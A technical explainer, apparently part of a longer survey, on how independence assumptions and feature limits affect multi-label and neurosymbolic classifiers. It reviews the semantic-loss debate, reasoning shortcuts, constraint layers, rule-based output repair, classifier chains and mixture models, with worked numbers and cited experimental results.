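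The guarantee requires many dimensions when inputs have many labels. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-based Link Prediction* (Badreddine, van Krieken and Serafini, 2025) applies the 2k + 1 result to databases of facts, where a question such as "which proteins does this drug affect?" can have thousands of correct answers. In one biomedical database, the largest set of answers has 29,328 items, so the formula gives 58,657 dimensions. Placing items that often occur together next to each other reduces the number of switches between present and absent, which lowers the requirement to 6,051 dimensions. The models tested in the paper had at most a few thousand dimensions, and usually 200 or 1,000.

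### Why fixing one limit leaves the other

The independence assumption does no harm when the input determines the labels, but a shortage of features still can. With the weights from the first example, the product for sky and sea without beach is

σ(s_sky) · σ(s_sea) · σ(−s_sky − s_sea)

The probability that the classifier assigns to sky and sea without a beach is at most 0.125, reached when every score is zero. A clear photograph of that scene therefore has a binary cross-entropy of at least −log 0.125 = 2.08, even though its labels are certain and their total correlation is zero. A third feature could bring the loss close to zero.

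Extra features do not remove the independence assumption. With two labels and two features, a classifier can predict any of the four states of a traffic light, but it still can't give "red only" and "green only" a probability of 0.5 each.

A more elaborate output layer can have the same shortcoming. Badreddine and colleagues compute each label's probability as a weighted average of several sigmoids, which removes the geometric limit on the scores without widening the layer. On the biomedical database, this raised the F1 score from 0.137 to 0.209 for one model and from 0.172 to 0.244 for another. Some of the gain may come from the small networks the method adds, because in related ranking experiments these networks alone accounted for about half of the improvement. The layer still outputs a separate probability for each label, so its joint distribution is still a product of per-label distributions.

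Modelling dependence does not make up for missing features either. Suppose a classifier keeps the two features from the first example, adds a bonus to every combination that contains both sky and sea, and predicts the combination with the highest total score. It can now represent dependence between sky and sea given the input, but it still can't predict beach alone. Leaving out sky and sea requires both of their scores to be negative, so the score for beach, which is their sum, is negative too.

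## Training on rules instead of labels: the dispute over independence

Training with binary cross-entropy gives correct per-label probabilities even when the labels depend on each other, but it requires the true value of every label. Neurosymbolic systems often have to learn without those values. A network computes a probability for each label, a fixed program combines the labels into an answer, and the training data contain only the answer. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. The data record whether the car should stop, but not which of the two was in view.

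The training loss then depends on the total probability of all label combinations that give the recorded answer. With a factorised output, that total is a sum of products, so the independence assumption is part of the loss and can affect what the network learns. Researchers have disagreed since 2024 about whether the assumption does harm.

### The semantic loss and its minima

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, proposed a widely used loss of this kind. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the output satisfies a rule:

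L = −log Σ_{y satisfying the rule} Π_i p_i^(y_i) · (1 − p_i)^(1 − y_i)

The rule "not both red and green" forbids only one of the four combinations, so the sum is 1 minus the probability of that one:

L = −log(1 − p_red · p_green)

If the probabilities of red and green are both 0.5, the loss is 0.288. With 0.9 for red and 0.1 for green, it falls to 0.094. It reaches zero only when one probability is zero, so to minimise the loss, the network must be certain that one particular light is off. Binary cross-entropy would push both probabilities back towards 0.5 for a light that is equally likely to be red or green. The semantic loss has no such effect, because it doesn't depend on which light is on.

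The derivative with respect to the red score is

p_red · p_green · (1 − p_red) / (1 − p_red · p_green)

and the derivative for green has 1 − p_green in place of 1 − p_red. Both are positive, so a training step lowers both scores, and it lowers the score of the less probable light faster. If red starts at 0.6 and green at 0.5, the derivatives are 0.17 and 0.21. A small accidental difference at the start therefore grows.

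A model that can represent any probability distribution over the combinations can reach zero loss without such certainty. Its loss is −log(1 − P(both on)), which is zero for any distribution over the other three combinations, including one that gives "red only" and "green only" a probability of 1/2 each.

Xu and colleagues added the semantic loss, multiplied by a weight, to an ordinary supervised loss so that a classifier could also learn from unlabelled pictures. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they used 100 labelled pictures and the rule that exactly one of the ten classes applies, and accuracy rose from 78.5% to 98.4%. The pressure towards certainty helped here because each picture shows one particular digit. Adding instead a term that favours confident predictions without using a rule gave 96.3%, so most of the gain probably came from the confidence.

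### The criticism of 2024

In *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, van Krieken and colleagues based a general criticism of the independence assumption on this pressure. By the support theorem, a factorised output minimises the semantic loss only if the labels it is certain about guarantee that the rule holds. Training therefore favours some permitted label combinations over others without evidence, unless the rule only fixes the values of certain labels.

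Van Krieken and colleagues also prove that the semantic loss of a factorised output is convex only for rules that simply fix certain labels. A loss is convex if its value halfway between two points is never above the average of its values at those points. For the traffic light, "red only" and "green only" both have zero loss, but the loss halfway between them, at 0.5 and 0.5, is 0.288, so it is not convex. For a model with a free probability for every combination of labels, the loss is always convex.

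The minima can also be disconnected, unlike those in the traffic light example, where the probabilities can change from "red only" to "green only" through "both off" without increasing the loss. Under the rule that exactly one of two labels is present (the XOR function), the only minima are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Any continuous path between them must cross a point where p_1 = p_2 = p. The probability of satisfying the rule there is 2p(1 − p), which is at most 0.5, so the loss must rise to at least 0.693 along the way. Minima are also isolated in MNIST addition, a benchmark in which a network sees two digits and learns only from their sum. A sum of 5, for example, has six isolated minima, from 0 + 5 to 5 + 0.

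Van Krieken and colleagues point out that these results describe the loss as a function of the probabilities for one input, not of the network's weights. A deep network's loss is non-convex in its weights whatever the output layer, so the geometry alone doesn't show how much harder training becomes. It also leaves out the effect of other inputs, which can move the network towards the correct minimum.

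Their own experiment also showed that a richer output does not by itself keep a model uncertain between the permitted combinations. They minimised the semantic loss for the traffic light directly, starting from outputs that gave "both on" a probability of 0.7. Factorised outputs ended with one light certainly off, as the theorem requires. Softmax outputs over the four combinations could have ended at any permitted distribution, but they tended to give nearly all the probability to a single combination. Adding a term that favours uncertainty, with a weight of 0.1, brought the softmax outputs close to equal probabilities for the three permitted combinations. With the same weight, the factorised outputs gave "both on" a probability of 0.023, because they cannot represent that even distribution.

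### The reply: include examples that break the rule

Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires replied in 2025 that the bias comes from an incomplete loss. They treat the rule as something to classify, so the training data contain inputs that satisfy it and inputs that violate it. The loss for an input that satisfies the rule is still −log(1 − p_red · p_green), but for one that violates it the loss is

−log(p_red · p_green)

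This is lowest when both probabilities are 1, so a network that always turns one light off does very badly on these examples. Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires call the version without this second term a "truncated" semantic loss and argue that the 2024 paper studied only that version.

Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires are only partly right about the history. Xu and colleagues' definition of the semantic loss has no separate term for violations, although applying it to the negated rule produces one. But Xu and colleagues did combine the semantic loss with a supervised loss, and Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires are right that this changes the result. Suppose labelled pictures of an ambiguous light show only red half the time and only green the other half. The sum of binary cross-entropy and the semantic loss, with the semantic loss given a weight of 1, is lowest when both probabilities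 are 0.39. The network stays uncertain, but both estimates are below the correct value of 0.5, and their product still gives "both on" a probability of 0.15.

In their experiment, handwritten ones and zeros stood for lamps that were on or off. The 3,200 training pairs were marked only as satisfying or violating the rule "not both on". The researchers oversampled pairs of two ones because the other three configurations all satisfy the rule. They trained each version 20 times and tested it on 50 pairs of each configuration.

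| Output | Training pairs | Result on the test pairs |
|---|---|---|
| A separate sigmoid network for each lamp | Satisfying and violating | High probability for the correct combination in all four cases |
| One softmax over the four combinations | Satisfying and violating | The same output dominated for all three permitted combinations |
| A separate sigmoid network for each lamp | Satisfying only | "Both off" for every pair, even two ones |

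The first result holds because the training data determine what both digits mean, although no training example labels either digit. Only "both on" violates the rule, so the networks must classify the ones in the violating pairs as on. When a one appears next to a zero in a pair that satisfies the rule, the zero must therefore be off. Without violating pairs, the networks could fit all the data perfectly by classifying every picture as off.

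The experiment is convincing evidence against the claim that independence always prevents a network from learning the correct labels. However, it does not cover the case in the 2024 paper, where every real traffic light obeys the rule, so there are no violating examples to train on.

### Why the softmax collapsed

The collapse of the softmax output is an instance of the winner-take-all effect. Zombori, Rissaki and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Unbiased Exploration in Partial Label Learning*, studied classifiers whose training inputs each have several acceptable outputs. The usual loss is −log P, where P is the total probability of the acceptable outputs. Gradient descent raises the score of acceptable output j in proportion to

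p_j · (1 − P) / P

Suppose A and B are both acceptable and have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2. A training step then raises their scores in the ratio 0.3 to 0.2, so A's lead grows with every step. Zombori and colleagues prove that, for a single training input and a network with one softmax layer, the acceptable output that starts with the highest probability ends up with all the probability. Their experiments show much the same behaviour in a deeper network.

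The effect can prevent a network from finding the right answer. In one test, the same input appeared twice, once with A and B as acceptable outputs and once with A and C, so only A fitted both. The researchers first trained the network to favour B and C. With 10 possible outputs, it then failed to find A in 20% of 30 trials, and with 100 outputs it failed in all 10 trials. They propose a different loss, the Libra-loss, which for k acceptable outputs is

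log(1 − P) − (1/k) Σ_j log p_j

where the sum covers the acceptable outputs. Its gradient raises all their scores by the same amount, so the ratios between their probabilities stay the same. With this loss, the network found A reliably.

Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires prove that the semantic loss is a special case of the loss −log P, with label combinations as the outputs. They conclude that the independence assumption protects a network from the winner-take-all effect. But their two models differed in more than independence. Each network in the factorised model received only its own picture, while the softmax network received both. The softmax network's three permitted outputs were also interchangeable, so the training data could not determine which one meant "red only".

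Van Krieken and colleagues separated the two differences in their 2025 rejoinder, *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*. They built a model that predicts the left digit first and then the right digit given the left, as a classifier chain does. It used the same classifier for both digits, and the second prediction received only one number summarising the left picture. This model can represent dependence, yet it read 99.9% of the digits correctly in the traffic-light task, as many as the independent model did. When the second prediction had fuller access to the left picture, the model became overconfident in one permitted combination, as the softmax did. The link between each label and its own picture therefore protected the network, and that link does not require independence.

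### Two digits that can trade places

The rejoinder's main experiment, XOR MNIST, uses the earlier task, in which the training data show only whether two handwritten digits differ. A model can therefore swap zeros and ones and still answer correctly. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut because the network gives the right answers but assigns the wrong meaning to the labels behind them.

Van Krieken and colleagues trained an independent model 20 times. All 20 runs learned to tell whether the digits differ, but 11 of them mistook each digit for the other. The data fit both readings equally well, so about half the runs could be expected to learn the wrong one. The swapped models were also as confident as the correct ones, which is the more serious fault.

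Unlike an independent model, a joint model can represent the uncertainty that the data justify without failing the task. To train it to do so, van Krieken and colleagues used a second loss, which pulls the output towards equal probabilities for all combinations that lead to the right answer. The table compares the two losses. The calibration error is the gap, in percentage points, between a model's confidence in its digit predictions and their accuracy.

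| Model | Loss | Traffic lights: digits correct | Traffic lights: calibration error | XOR: answers correct | XOR: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Semantic | 99.9% | 0.2 | 99.8% | 55.0 |
| Independent | Equal probabilities | 46.3% | 30.2 | 51.5% | 28.7 |
| Softmax over combinations | Semantic | 69.3% | 29.7 | 99.7% | 45.0 |
| Softmax over combinations | Equal probabilities | 75.7% | 0.8 | 99.7% | 6.6 |
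| Left digit, then right | Semantic | 99.9% | 0.1 | 99.9% | 55.0 |
| Left digit, then right | Equal probabilities | 88.8% | 15.0 | 99.9% | 10.2 |

With the semantic loss, the model that predicts the digits in turn was as overconfident on XOR as the independent model, even though it can represent dependence. With the second loss, both joint models answered almost every XOR question correctly and had much lower calibration errors, while the independent model did little better than guessing. Van Krieken and colleagues accept that an expressive model also needs a suitable loss and architecture.

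In their results, no single model and loss did well on both tasks, which is a stronger reason for reservation. The model that predicts the digits in turn did well on the traffic lights only with the semantic loss, and on XOR only with the other loss. With that other loss, the softmax had a low calibration error on both tasks but classified only 75.7% of the traffic-light digits correctly. A model would score about the same if it gave each of the three permitted combinations a third of the probability, and so remained uncertain about digits that the data identify. To choose the right loss, a developer would have to know in advance whether the rule and the data leave the labels ambiguous.

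The rejoinder also proves that a factorised output can rarely express this kind of doubt. Each true label combination has a set of combinations that some reading consistent with the data puts in its place. For "zero, one", the set is "zero, one" and "one, zero". A factorised output can spread its probability over the whole set and still give the right answer only if the set is formed by fixing some labels and letting the others take any value. It can represent every possible weighting of the set only if the set contains one combination, or two that differ in a single label. The XOR pair meets neither condition, because its two combinations differ in both labels. A program whose answer depends only on the first of two labels meets both, since the second label can take any value, but such a program is of little practical use.

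### Whether the data fix the labels

The two sides' experiments are compatible. In the traffic-light task, the data determine what each digit means, so certainty is justified and a factorised output can represent it. In XOR MNIST, the data support two readings, and a factorised output trained to give correct answers can represent only one of them.

A model that swaps zeros and ones still answers every XOR question correctly, so the swap doesn't matter to someone who needs only the answer. But it can cause errors when another program reuses the labels. Marconato and colleagues imagine a self-driving car whose network has learned to report pedestrians as red lights. This never led to a wrong decision in training because both require a stop. A new rule then allows the car to pass red lights in an emergency if no pedestrian is in the way, and the car drives towards a pedestrian because the network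 reports only a red light.

A network whose outputs reflected its uncertainty would show where more information is needed, though it would not remove the ambiguity. Marconato and colleagues describe a method in which people label the most uncertain concepts first, which resolves shortcuts with fewer annotations. In XOR MNIST, if one network classifies both digits, a single labelled image would be enough to distinguish the two possible readings. This ambiguity does not arise for a classifier trained on the true labels, because swapping two labels would immediately raise its binary cross-entropy.

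A second task can also reduce the ambiguity. If a network learns only that 2 and 3 add up to 5 and that 4 and 5 add up to 9, it may read 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6. Marconato and colleagues point out that also training on the products excludes this reading, since 4 × 1 is not 6. (Exchanging 2 and 3 would still fit both pairs, so the data would need a further pair, such as 2 and 4.)

Papers from 2026 have largely accepted the rejoinder's result. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) cites it as established. According to *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026), an independent model commits to one of the possible readings without evidence for preferring it. This is correct, but the XOR results show that a model without the independence assumption can also do this under the semantic loss.

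Some researchers still hold a narrower version of the opposing view. *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (2025) also argues that a program with extra variables can model dependence from factorised probabilities. Van Krieken and colleagues note that the standard benchmarks come with fixed programs that lack such variables. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, which came out of an October 2026 workshop, treats independence as a modelling choice but accepts the results on shortcuts for models that assume independence.

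Another option is to keep the factorised output and supply the missing information through the loss. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) does this with background knowledge about which label combinations are more plausible. This knowledge can favour the correct reading only if it distinguishes between the candidates. For XOR MNIST, a prior that treated zeros and ones alike would leave the network with the same two readings.

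## Enforcing logical rules on the outputs

A developer who knows the rules can keep a separate probability for each label and still prevent contradictory predictions. This takes an extra step that compares the labels, either after training or in a final layer of the network. Penalizing violations during training is a weaker alternative.

### Reconciling a hierarchy after training

Suppose again that sea implies sky, and that a network gives sea a probability of 0.6 and sky 0.4. Obozinski and colleagues compared 11 methods for reconciling such probabilities when predicting protein functions. Each method ensures that a specific label is never more probable than the general labels above it. The table applies four of the methods to this photograph, and then to a second photograph whose probabilities already obey the rule.

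| Method | What it does | Sea 0.6, sky 0.4 | Sea 0.6, sky 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | Raises a label to the highest probability among the labels below it | 0.6 and 0.6 | unchanged |
| And | Multiplies a label's probability by those of the labels above it | 0.24 and 0.4 | 0.48 and 0.8 |
| Or | Combines a label with those below it as if they were independent | 0.6 and 0.76 | 0.6 and 0.92 |
| Isotonic regression | Makes the smallest total squared change that restores the order | 0.5 and 0.5 | unchanged |

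"And" and "Or" change the second photograph's probabilities because they treat sea and sky as independent, although the rule links them. If 0.6 and 0.8 were correct, each method would replace a correct value with a wrong one.

Isotonic regression can't increase the total squared error of the probabilities. The pairs of probabilities that obey the rule form a convex set, which includes the true pair. Isotonic regression moves an estimate from outside this set to the nearest point in it, which brings the estimate closer to every point in the set. If the true probabilities are 0.3 for sea and 0.4 for sky, the squared error falls from 0.09 to 0.05. But part of the error has spread from sea to sky, whose estimate was correct before and is now off by 0.1.

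Obozinski and colleagues measured precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, at fixed levels of recall, the share of true labels that a method finds. Isotonic regression had a better record of statistically significant wins and losses than the unreconciled probabilities in all but 4 of 360 settings. Many of the other methods lowered precision. For the protein described earlier with contradictory predictions, isotonic regression removed the false "protein homodimerization activity" and restored "catalytic activity" and "transferase activity". It could not restore a third missed function because the set contained no narrower label that indicated it.

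Valentini (2014), in *Hierarchical Ensemble Methods for Protein Function Prediction*, reports that methods of this kind generally raise precision but lower recall. This is expected of methods that delete a specific label when a general one is missing, because they only remove predictions, unlike "Max", which only adds them.

### Building the hierarchy into the network

Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz (2021), in *Multi-Label Classification Neural Networks with Hard Logical Constraints*, make "Max" the last layer of the network. If h_B is the sigmoid output for label B, the final output for label A is

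max h_B, taken over A and all labels below it

Sky can then never have a lower output than sea, so the decisions obey the hierarchy at any common threshold.

Ordinary binary cross-entropy can train this layer in the wrong direction. Suppose a photograph shows sky but no sea, and the network gives sea 0.3 and sky 0.1. The layer raises sky to 0.3, and the loss is

−log(1 − h_sea) − log h_sea

The second term is the loss for sky, whose output now comes from sea. The derivative with respect to h_sea is 1/0.7 − 1/0.3 = −1.9, so training raises the output for sea, even though sea is absent, and leaves h_sky unchanged. The problem grows with the number of general labels. If an absent label has the highest output and ten more general labels above it are present, cross-entropy raises its output to 10/11.

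Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz therefore change the loss for each present label so that it takes the maximum only over present labels. In the example, the loss becomes −log(1 − h_sea) − log h_sky. Its derivatives are now 1.4 for h_sea and −10 for h_sky, so training lowers h_sea and raises h_sky.

They tested the two parts separately on eight datasets of gene functions, using the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. On average, applying the layer only after training gave 0.244, and training through the layer with ordinary cross-entropy gave 0.242. The layer guarantees consistency without the matching loss, but adding the loss raised the average to 0.264 and improved the score on all eight datasets.

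### If-then rules with several conditions

The same paper extends the layer to rules whose conditions require some labels to be present and others absent. For example, if a medical image shows the abdomen but not the upper abdomen, it shows the lower abdomen. (The paper's version also has a middle part.) An image that shows either part also shows the abdomen. Suppose the network outputs 0.6 for abdomen, 0.2 for upper abdomen and 0.3 for lower abdomen.

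1. The layer computes how well the rule's conditions hold. It takes the smallest of the outputs for labels that must be present and of 1 minus the outputs for labels that must be absent, here min(0.6, 1 − 0.2) = 0.6.
2. It raises the label in the rule's conclusion to at least this value, so lower abdomen goes from 0.3 to 0.6.
3. Thresholding at 0.5 now assigns abdomen and lower abdomen, where the network alone would have assigned abdomen without either part.

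If the image actually shows the upper abdomen, the network made one mistake by missing that label, and the layer added another. Ordinary cross-entropy would then lower the output for abdomen, although abdomen is present. The matching loss instead raises the outputs for both abdomen and upper abdomen.

The layer only adds labels, so it can't enforce "not both red and green", which requires removing one. Most of the ROAD-R rules for road scenes have this form. The layer also doesn't allow circular sets of rules, such as "if not upper, then lower" together with "if not lower, then upper". When the network predicts neither label, either rule could add a label, and nothing determines which should apply first.

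### Penalties in the loss

A penalty can handle rules of any form. For ROAD-R, Giunchiglia and colleagues added this term to the training loss:

α Σ_r (1 − t(r))

Here t(r) is the degree, between 0 and 1, to which the outputs satisfy rule r, and α is the weight of the penalty. They computed t(r) with three kinds of fuzzy logic, which extends "and" and "or" to values between true and false. For the rule "not both red and green", where p and q are the outputs for red and green, the penalties are as follows.

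| Fuzzy logic | Penalty | Red 0.7, green 0.6 | Red 0.5, green 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | p · q | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| Gödel | min(p, q) | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Łukasiewicz | max(0, p + q − 1) | 0.30 | 0 |

The last column shows the light that is equally likely to be red or green. Its probabilities are correct, but two of the penalties would push the network away from them, as the semantic loss does. The Łukasiewicz penalty is zero whenever the two probabilities add up to at most 1, which correct probabilities always do. By the union bound, this penalty is also zero for correct probabilities under longer rules that require at least one of several conditions.

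A penalty for breaking the rules does not guarantee that predictions obey them, because training balances the penalty against the other losses and no step checks the output for a new input. In the ROAD-R experiments, none of the penalties significantly reduced the number of contradictory predictions, even with α = 100.

### Correcting the output

A program can guarantee that outputs satisfy arbitrary rules by replacing each contradictory prediction with an admissible one. Giunchiglia and colleagues first chose the admissible combination that changes the fewest labels. Finding it is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast for every set of rules. They used a MaxSAT solver, which satisfies all the rules while keeping as many predicted labels as possible. On ROAD-R, this took about a millisecond per prediction.

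Several repairs can require the same number of changes. If a network gives red 0.9 and green 0.55 and a rule forbids predicting both, removing either label repairs the prediction. Giunchiglia and colleagues therefore also tried giving each change a penalty, equal to the label's average precision times the network's confidence in its decision. If both labels have an average precision of 0.6, the penalty is 0.54 for removing red and 0.33 for removing green, so the solver removes green.

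The table gives the results for RCGRU, the recurrent model that did best after repair. The measure is frame mean average precision (frame mAP), which runs from 0 to 100. A detected box counts as correct only if the area it shares with the true box is at least half of the area the two cover together.

| Version of RCGRU | Frame mAP | Always obeys the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired | 30.78 | no |
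| Łukasiewicz penalty | 31.78 | no |
| Correction with the fewest changes | 30.56 | yes |
| Correction weighted by precision and confidence | 30.78 | yes |
| Łukasiewicz penalty and weighted correction | 31.81 | yes |

The best repaired model gained 1.03 points. Nearly all of the gain came from the penalty, while the correction supplied the guarantee. These are the best results over several penalty weights and thresholds, so differences of a few hundredths of a point mean little. Across the six video models, the best combination of penalty and correction gained between 0.19 and 1.38 points.

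Correcting the outputs with the fewest changes lowered the score of all six models. This can happen even when every probability is right, because average precision is computed separately for each label. The distant figure in the earlier example has probabilities of 0.9 for crossing and 0.45 each for pedestrian and cyclist. Thresholding assigns only crossing, with an expected 1.0 wrong labels. Adding pedestrian satisfies the rule and raises the chance that the whole combination is right from 0 to 0.45, but it also raises the expected number of wrong labels to 1.1.

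Correction can't lower the share of fully correct combinations if the true labels always obey the rules, because a prediction that breaks the rules is already wrong. Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt (2026) measured this share on generated datasets with known rules in *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity*. They compared a solver that makes the fewest changes with CCN+, a successor to the if-then layer that takes part in training. The table gives the gain over an ordinary network in percentage points.

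| Training examples | Solver | CCN+ |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | +5.3 | +0.8 |
| 400 | +6.1 | 0.0 |
| 4,000 | +2.9 | −0.6 |
| 16,000 | +1.7 | −1.3 |

The solver helped most when data were scarce, presumably because a network trained on more examples makes fewer contradictory predictions. In a related test with two rules per label, 10.5% of the ordinary network's predictions broke a rule, and the solver raised the share of fully correct predictions by 3.9 points. It therefore corrected roughly a third of the contradictory predictions, while the rest satisfied the rules but were still wrong. The benchmark may favour the solver, because one of its two ways of generating consistent data uses the same repair as the solver.

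### What newer layers cost

An exact layer has to work out which values the rules still allow, and this can become very slow. *CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) does most of this work once, before training. It orders the variables, each of which is either a yes-or-no label or a choice among several classes. Starting from the last variable, it derives what the rules imply for the earlier ones alone. For each input, the layer then goes through the variables in order, keeps the network's preferred value if the rules still allow it, and otherwise takes the most probable allowed value.

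The layer also adjusts the probabilities so that the chosen value has the highest one. If the network gives yellow 0.3, red 0.5 and blue 0.2, but the rules require yellow, the layer averages yellow and red to get 0.4, then sets yellow just above that and red just below.

The result depends on the order in which the layer processes the labels. If the rule is "not both red and green" and the network outputs 0.6 for red and 0.9 for green, a layer that starts with red keeps red and rejects green, even though green had the higher output.

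Konathala and colleagues measured training time on sums of handwritten digits, with a limit of five seconds per training example. For two digits, one pass through the training data took 1.5 seconds with CASPER and 26.9 seconds with CCN+. For 16 digits, CASPER took 5.9 seconds and CCN+ exceeded the limit. For 1,024 digits, CASPER took 240 seconds. However, CASPER's preparation step can take exponentially long when the rules link many variables to each other.

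Another test of the layers used maps from a computer game, where the network has to predict the path with the lowest total weight from one corner to the other. The rules require a connected path that reaches the goal. The table gives percentages of test maps.

| Method | Valid path, 12×12 grid | Cheapest path, 12×12 grid | Valid path, 30×30 grid | Cheapest path, 30×30 grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
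| Network alone | 62.5 | 59.7 | 6.4 | 5.1 |
| CCN+ | 100 | 74.2 | too slow | too slow |
| CASPER, added after training | 100 | 78.3 | 100 | 11.5 |
| CASPER, in training and prediction | 100 | 78.7 | 100 | 12.1 |

On the larger maps, every path was valid but only about one in eight was optimal. Training with the layer improved results by less than one point over adding it to an already trained network, so a developer could get most of the benefit without retraining.

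### Rules that are missing or false

A layer can enforce only the rules it is given. Giunchiglia and colleagues point out that their rules for road scenes may be incomplete, so a corrected prediction can still describe an impossible scene.

A false rule does more harm in a layer than in a penalty, because the layer applies it to every input regardless of the evidence. The ROAD-R rules leave out "pedestrians should cross at crossings" because people don't always do so. *Machine Learning with Requirements* (Giunchiglia and colleagues) describes how, in March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car fatally injured a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from a designated crossing. A layer with that rule would have had to change a correct description of the scene. The paper recommends that developers revise the rules as they build the model.

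Some rules come from data rather than experts. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz used a program to extract if-then rules from 16 standard datasets. Such a rule may exist only because a combination of labels happened not to occur in the data, and a layer enforcing it would forbid that combination if it appeared later. Other rules hold only for some inputs. *DisjunctiveNet* (2026) handles these with a layer that enforces combinations of linear constraints, which can change with the input.

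### Dependence that no rule describes

Most dependent labels make each other more or less likely without requiring or excluding each other. In the earlier example, two labels are both present with probability 0.4, both absent with probability 0.4, and each present alone with probability 0.1. All four combinations occur, so no valid rule forbids any of them, and a correction step changes nothing. The product of the per-label probabilities still does not capture this dependence.

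Even with a valid rule, a repaired prediction does not show how likely the alternatives were. When the light is equally likely to be red or green, a correction step can return either "red only" or "green only", and the rule allows both. The step returns only one combination, so it can't show that each has a probability of 0.5.

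## Models that represent dependence between labels

To give "red only" and "green only" a probability of 0.5 each, a network needs an output that is not factorised. Many networks still have a factorised output even though their designers describe them as modelling label dependence. One way to check is to keep the input fixed, enter the true value of one label, and see whether the probability of another label changes. It cannot change in a factorised output, which has no place to enter that value.

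### Label graphs and attention

A label graph links labels that tend to occur together, and the network repeatedly mixes the vectors of linked labels. Label attention also mixes label vectors, but with weights that the network computes from the vectors themselves. As with HyperLabel, the output is still factorised if the last step is one sigmoid per label, because all the mixing happens before that step.

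A classifier chain can have the same limit. *SRCWDNet* (Amir, 2026) classifies aerial and satellite images with a label graph followed by a "Neural Classifier Chain", which predicts common labels first and uses the results to predict rarer ones. The chain usually passes on the true labels during training, but at test time it passes on its own probabilities.

In the traffic light example, suppose the score for green is 10 − 20r, where r is the value passed on for red. The probability of green is then 0.00005 when r = 1 and 0.99995 when r = 0. These values are almost exactly right for a light that is either red or green. But if the network passes on its probability of 0.5 for red, the score is 0 and green also gets 0.5. The weights contain the dependence, but averaging over red before computing green removes it from the output. The chain network of Touw and van de Velden also passes on probabilities,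 so its output is factorised too.

On MLRSNet, an image dataset with 60 labels, Amir's label graph raised the weighted F1 score from 0.9186 to 0.9298, and the chain raised it to 0.9324. A graph built only from co-occurrence counts lowered it to 0.9167. Both gains must come from better per-label probabilities. The complete system still got at least one label wrong in 42% of the images.

### Classifier chains

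A true classifier chain uses the product rule of probability:

P(y | x) = P(y_1 | x) · P(y_2 | x, y_1) · … · P(y_n | x, y_1, …, y_(n−1))

The chain rule of probability holds for every joint distribution, so a classifier chain with sufficiently flexible classifiers can represent any of them. For the ambiguous light, red has probability 0.5, and green has probability 0 if red is on and 1 if red is off.

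In a classifier chain, each classifier trains on the input and the true values of the earlier labels. The loss is still a sum of binary cross-entropies, but each p_i now depends on the earlier labels, so the sum equals −log P(y | x) without any independence assumption. Its lowest expected value is the joint entropy, rather than the joint entropy plus the total correlation. With linear classifiers, the chain needs one extra weight for each pair of labels.

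Finding the most probable combination is harder than training. Read, Martino and Luengo (2012), in *Efficient Monte Carlo Methods for Multi-Dimensional Learning with Classifier Chains*, describe the label combinations as paths through a tree that branches at every label. The original method greedily takes the more probable value at each branch and never goes back. This can miss the joint mode even if every probability is right. In the earlier example, exactly one of A, B and C is present, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. A greedy chain that starts with A leaves it out, because 0.4 is below 0.5. B and C are then equally likely, and the chain ends with one of them alone, a combination with probability 0.3. If the chain starts with B, it leaves B out, and the probability of A rises to 0.4/0.7 = 0.57. The chain then predicts A alone, the joint mode.

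An exhaustive search avoids this problem but must examine 2^n paths, which Read and colleagues call intractable for more than about ten labels. Beam search is a compromise that keeps only the most probable partial paths. With 15 paths and 20 labels, it computes at most 600 branch probabilities, while the full tree has more than a million complete paths. Another method draws random label combinations by going down the chain and sampling each label from its conditional probability, so probable combinations turn up often.

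The order of the labels in a classifier chain matters in practice because the classifiers are imperfect and some orders make their task easier. For example, a linear classifier can predict XOR if OR and AND come before it in the chain, but not if XOR comes first. With perfect classifiers, the order would make no difference, because the product rule holds for every order. Ten labels have 3,628,800 possible orders, so Read and colleagues search through them by random sampling during training, and others average the predictions of several chains with random orders.

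Mistakes also spread along a chain. In training, each classifier receives the correct earlier labels, but in use it receives the chain's own predictions. Suppose the first prediction is right for 90% of inputs, and the second is right 95% of the time when the first is right but only 40% of the time when the first is wrong. The second prediction is then right for 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 89.5% of inputs, so a separate classifier with 91% accuracy would do better on that label.

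### Mixtures of factorised outputs

A mixture keeps the product but uses several of them. It has K components, each with its own per-label probabilities p_ik and a weight π_k, and the weights add up to one:

P(y | x) = Σ_k π_k(x) Π_i p_ik(x)^(y_i) · (1 − p_ik(x))^(1 − y_i)

Two mixture components are enough to represent the light that is either red or green. One gives red a probability of 1 and green a probability of 0, the other does the reverse, and each has a weight of 0.5.

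| Combination | First component | Second component | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red only | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Green only | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a mixture model, the labels are independent within each component. They are dependent overall because the component is unknown, as the hidden coin is in the programs of Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires.

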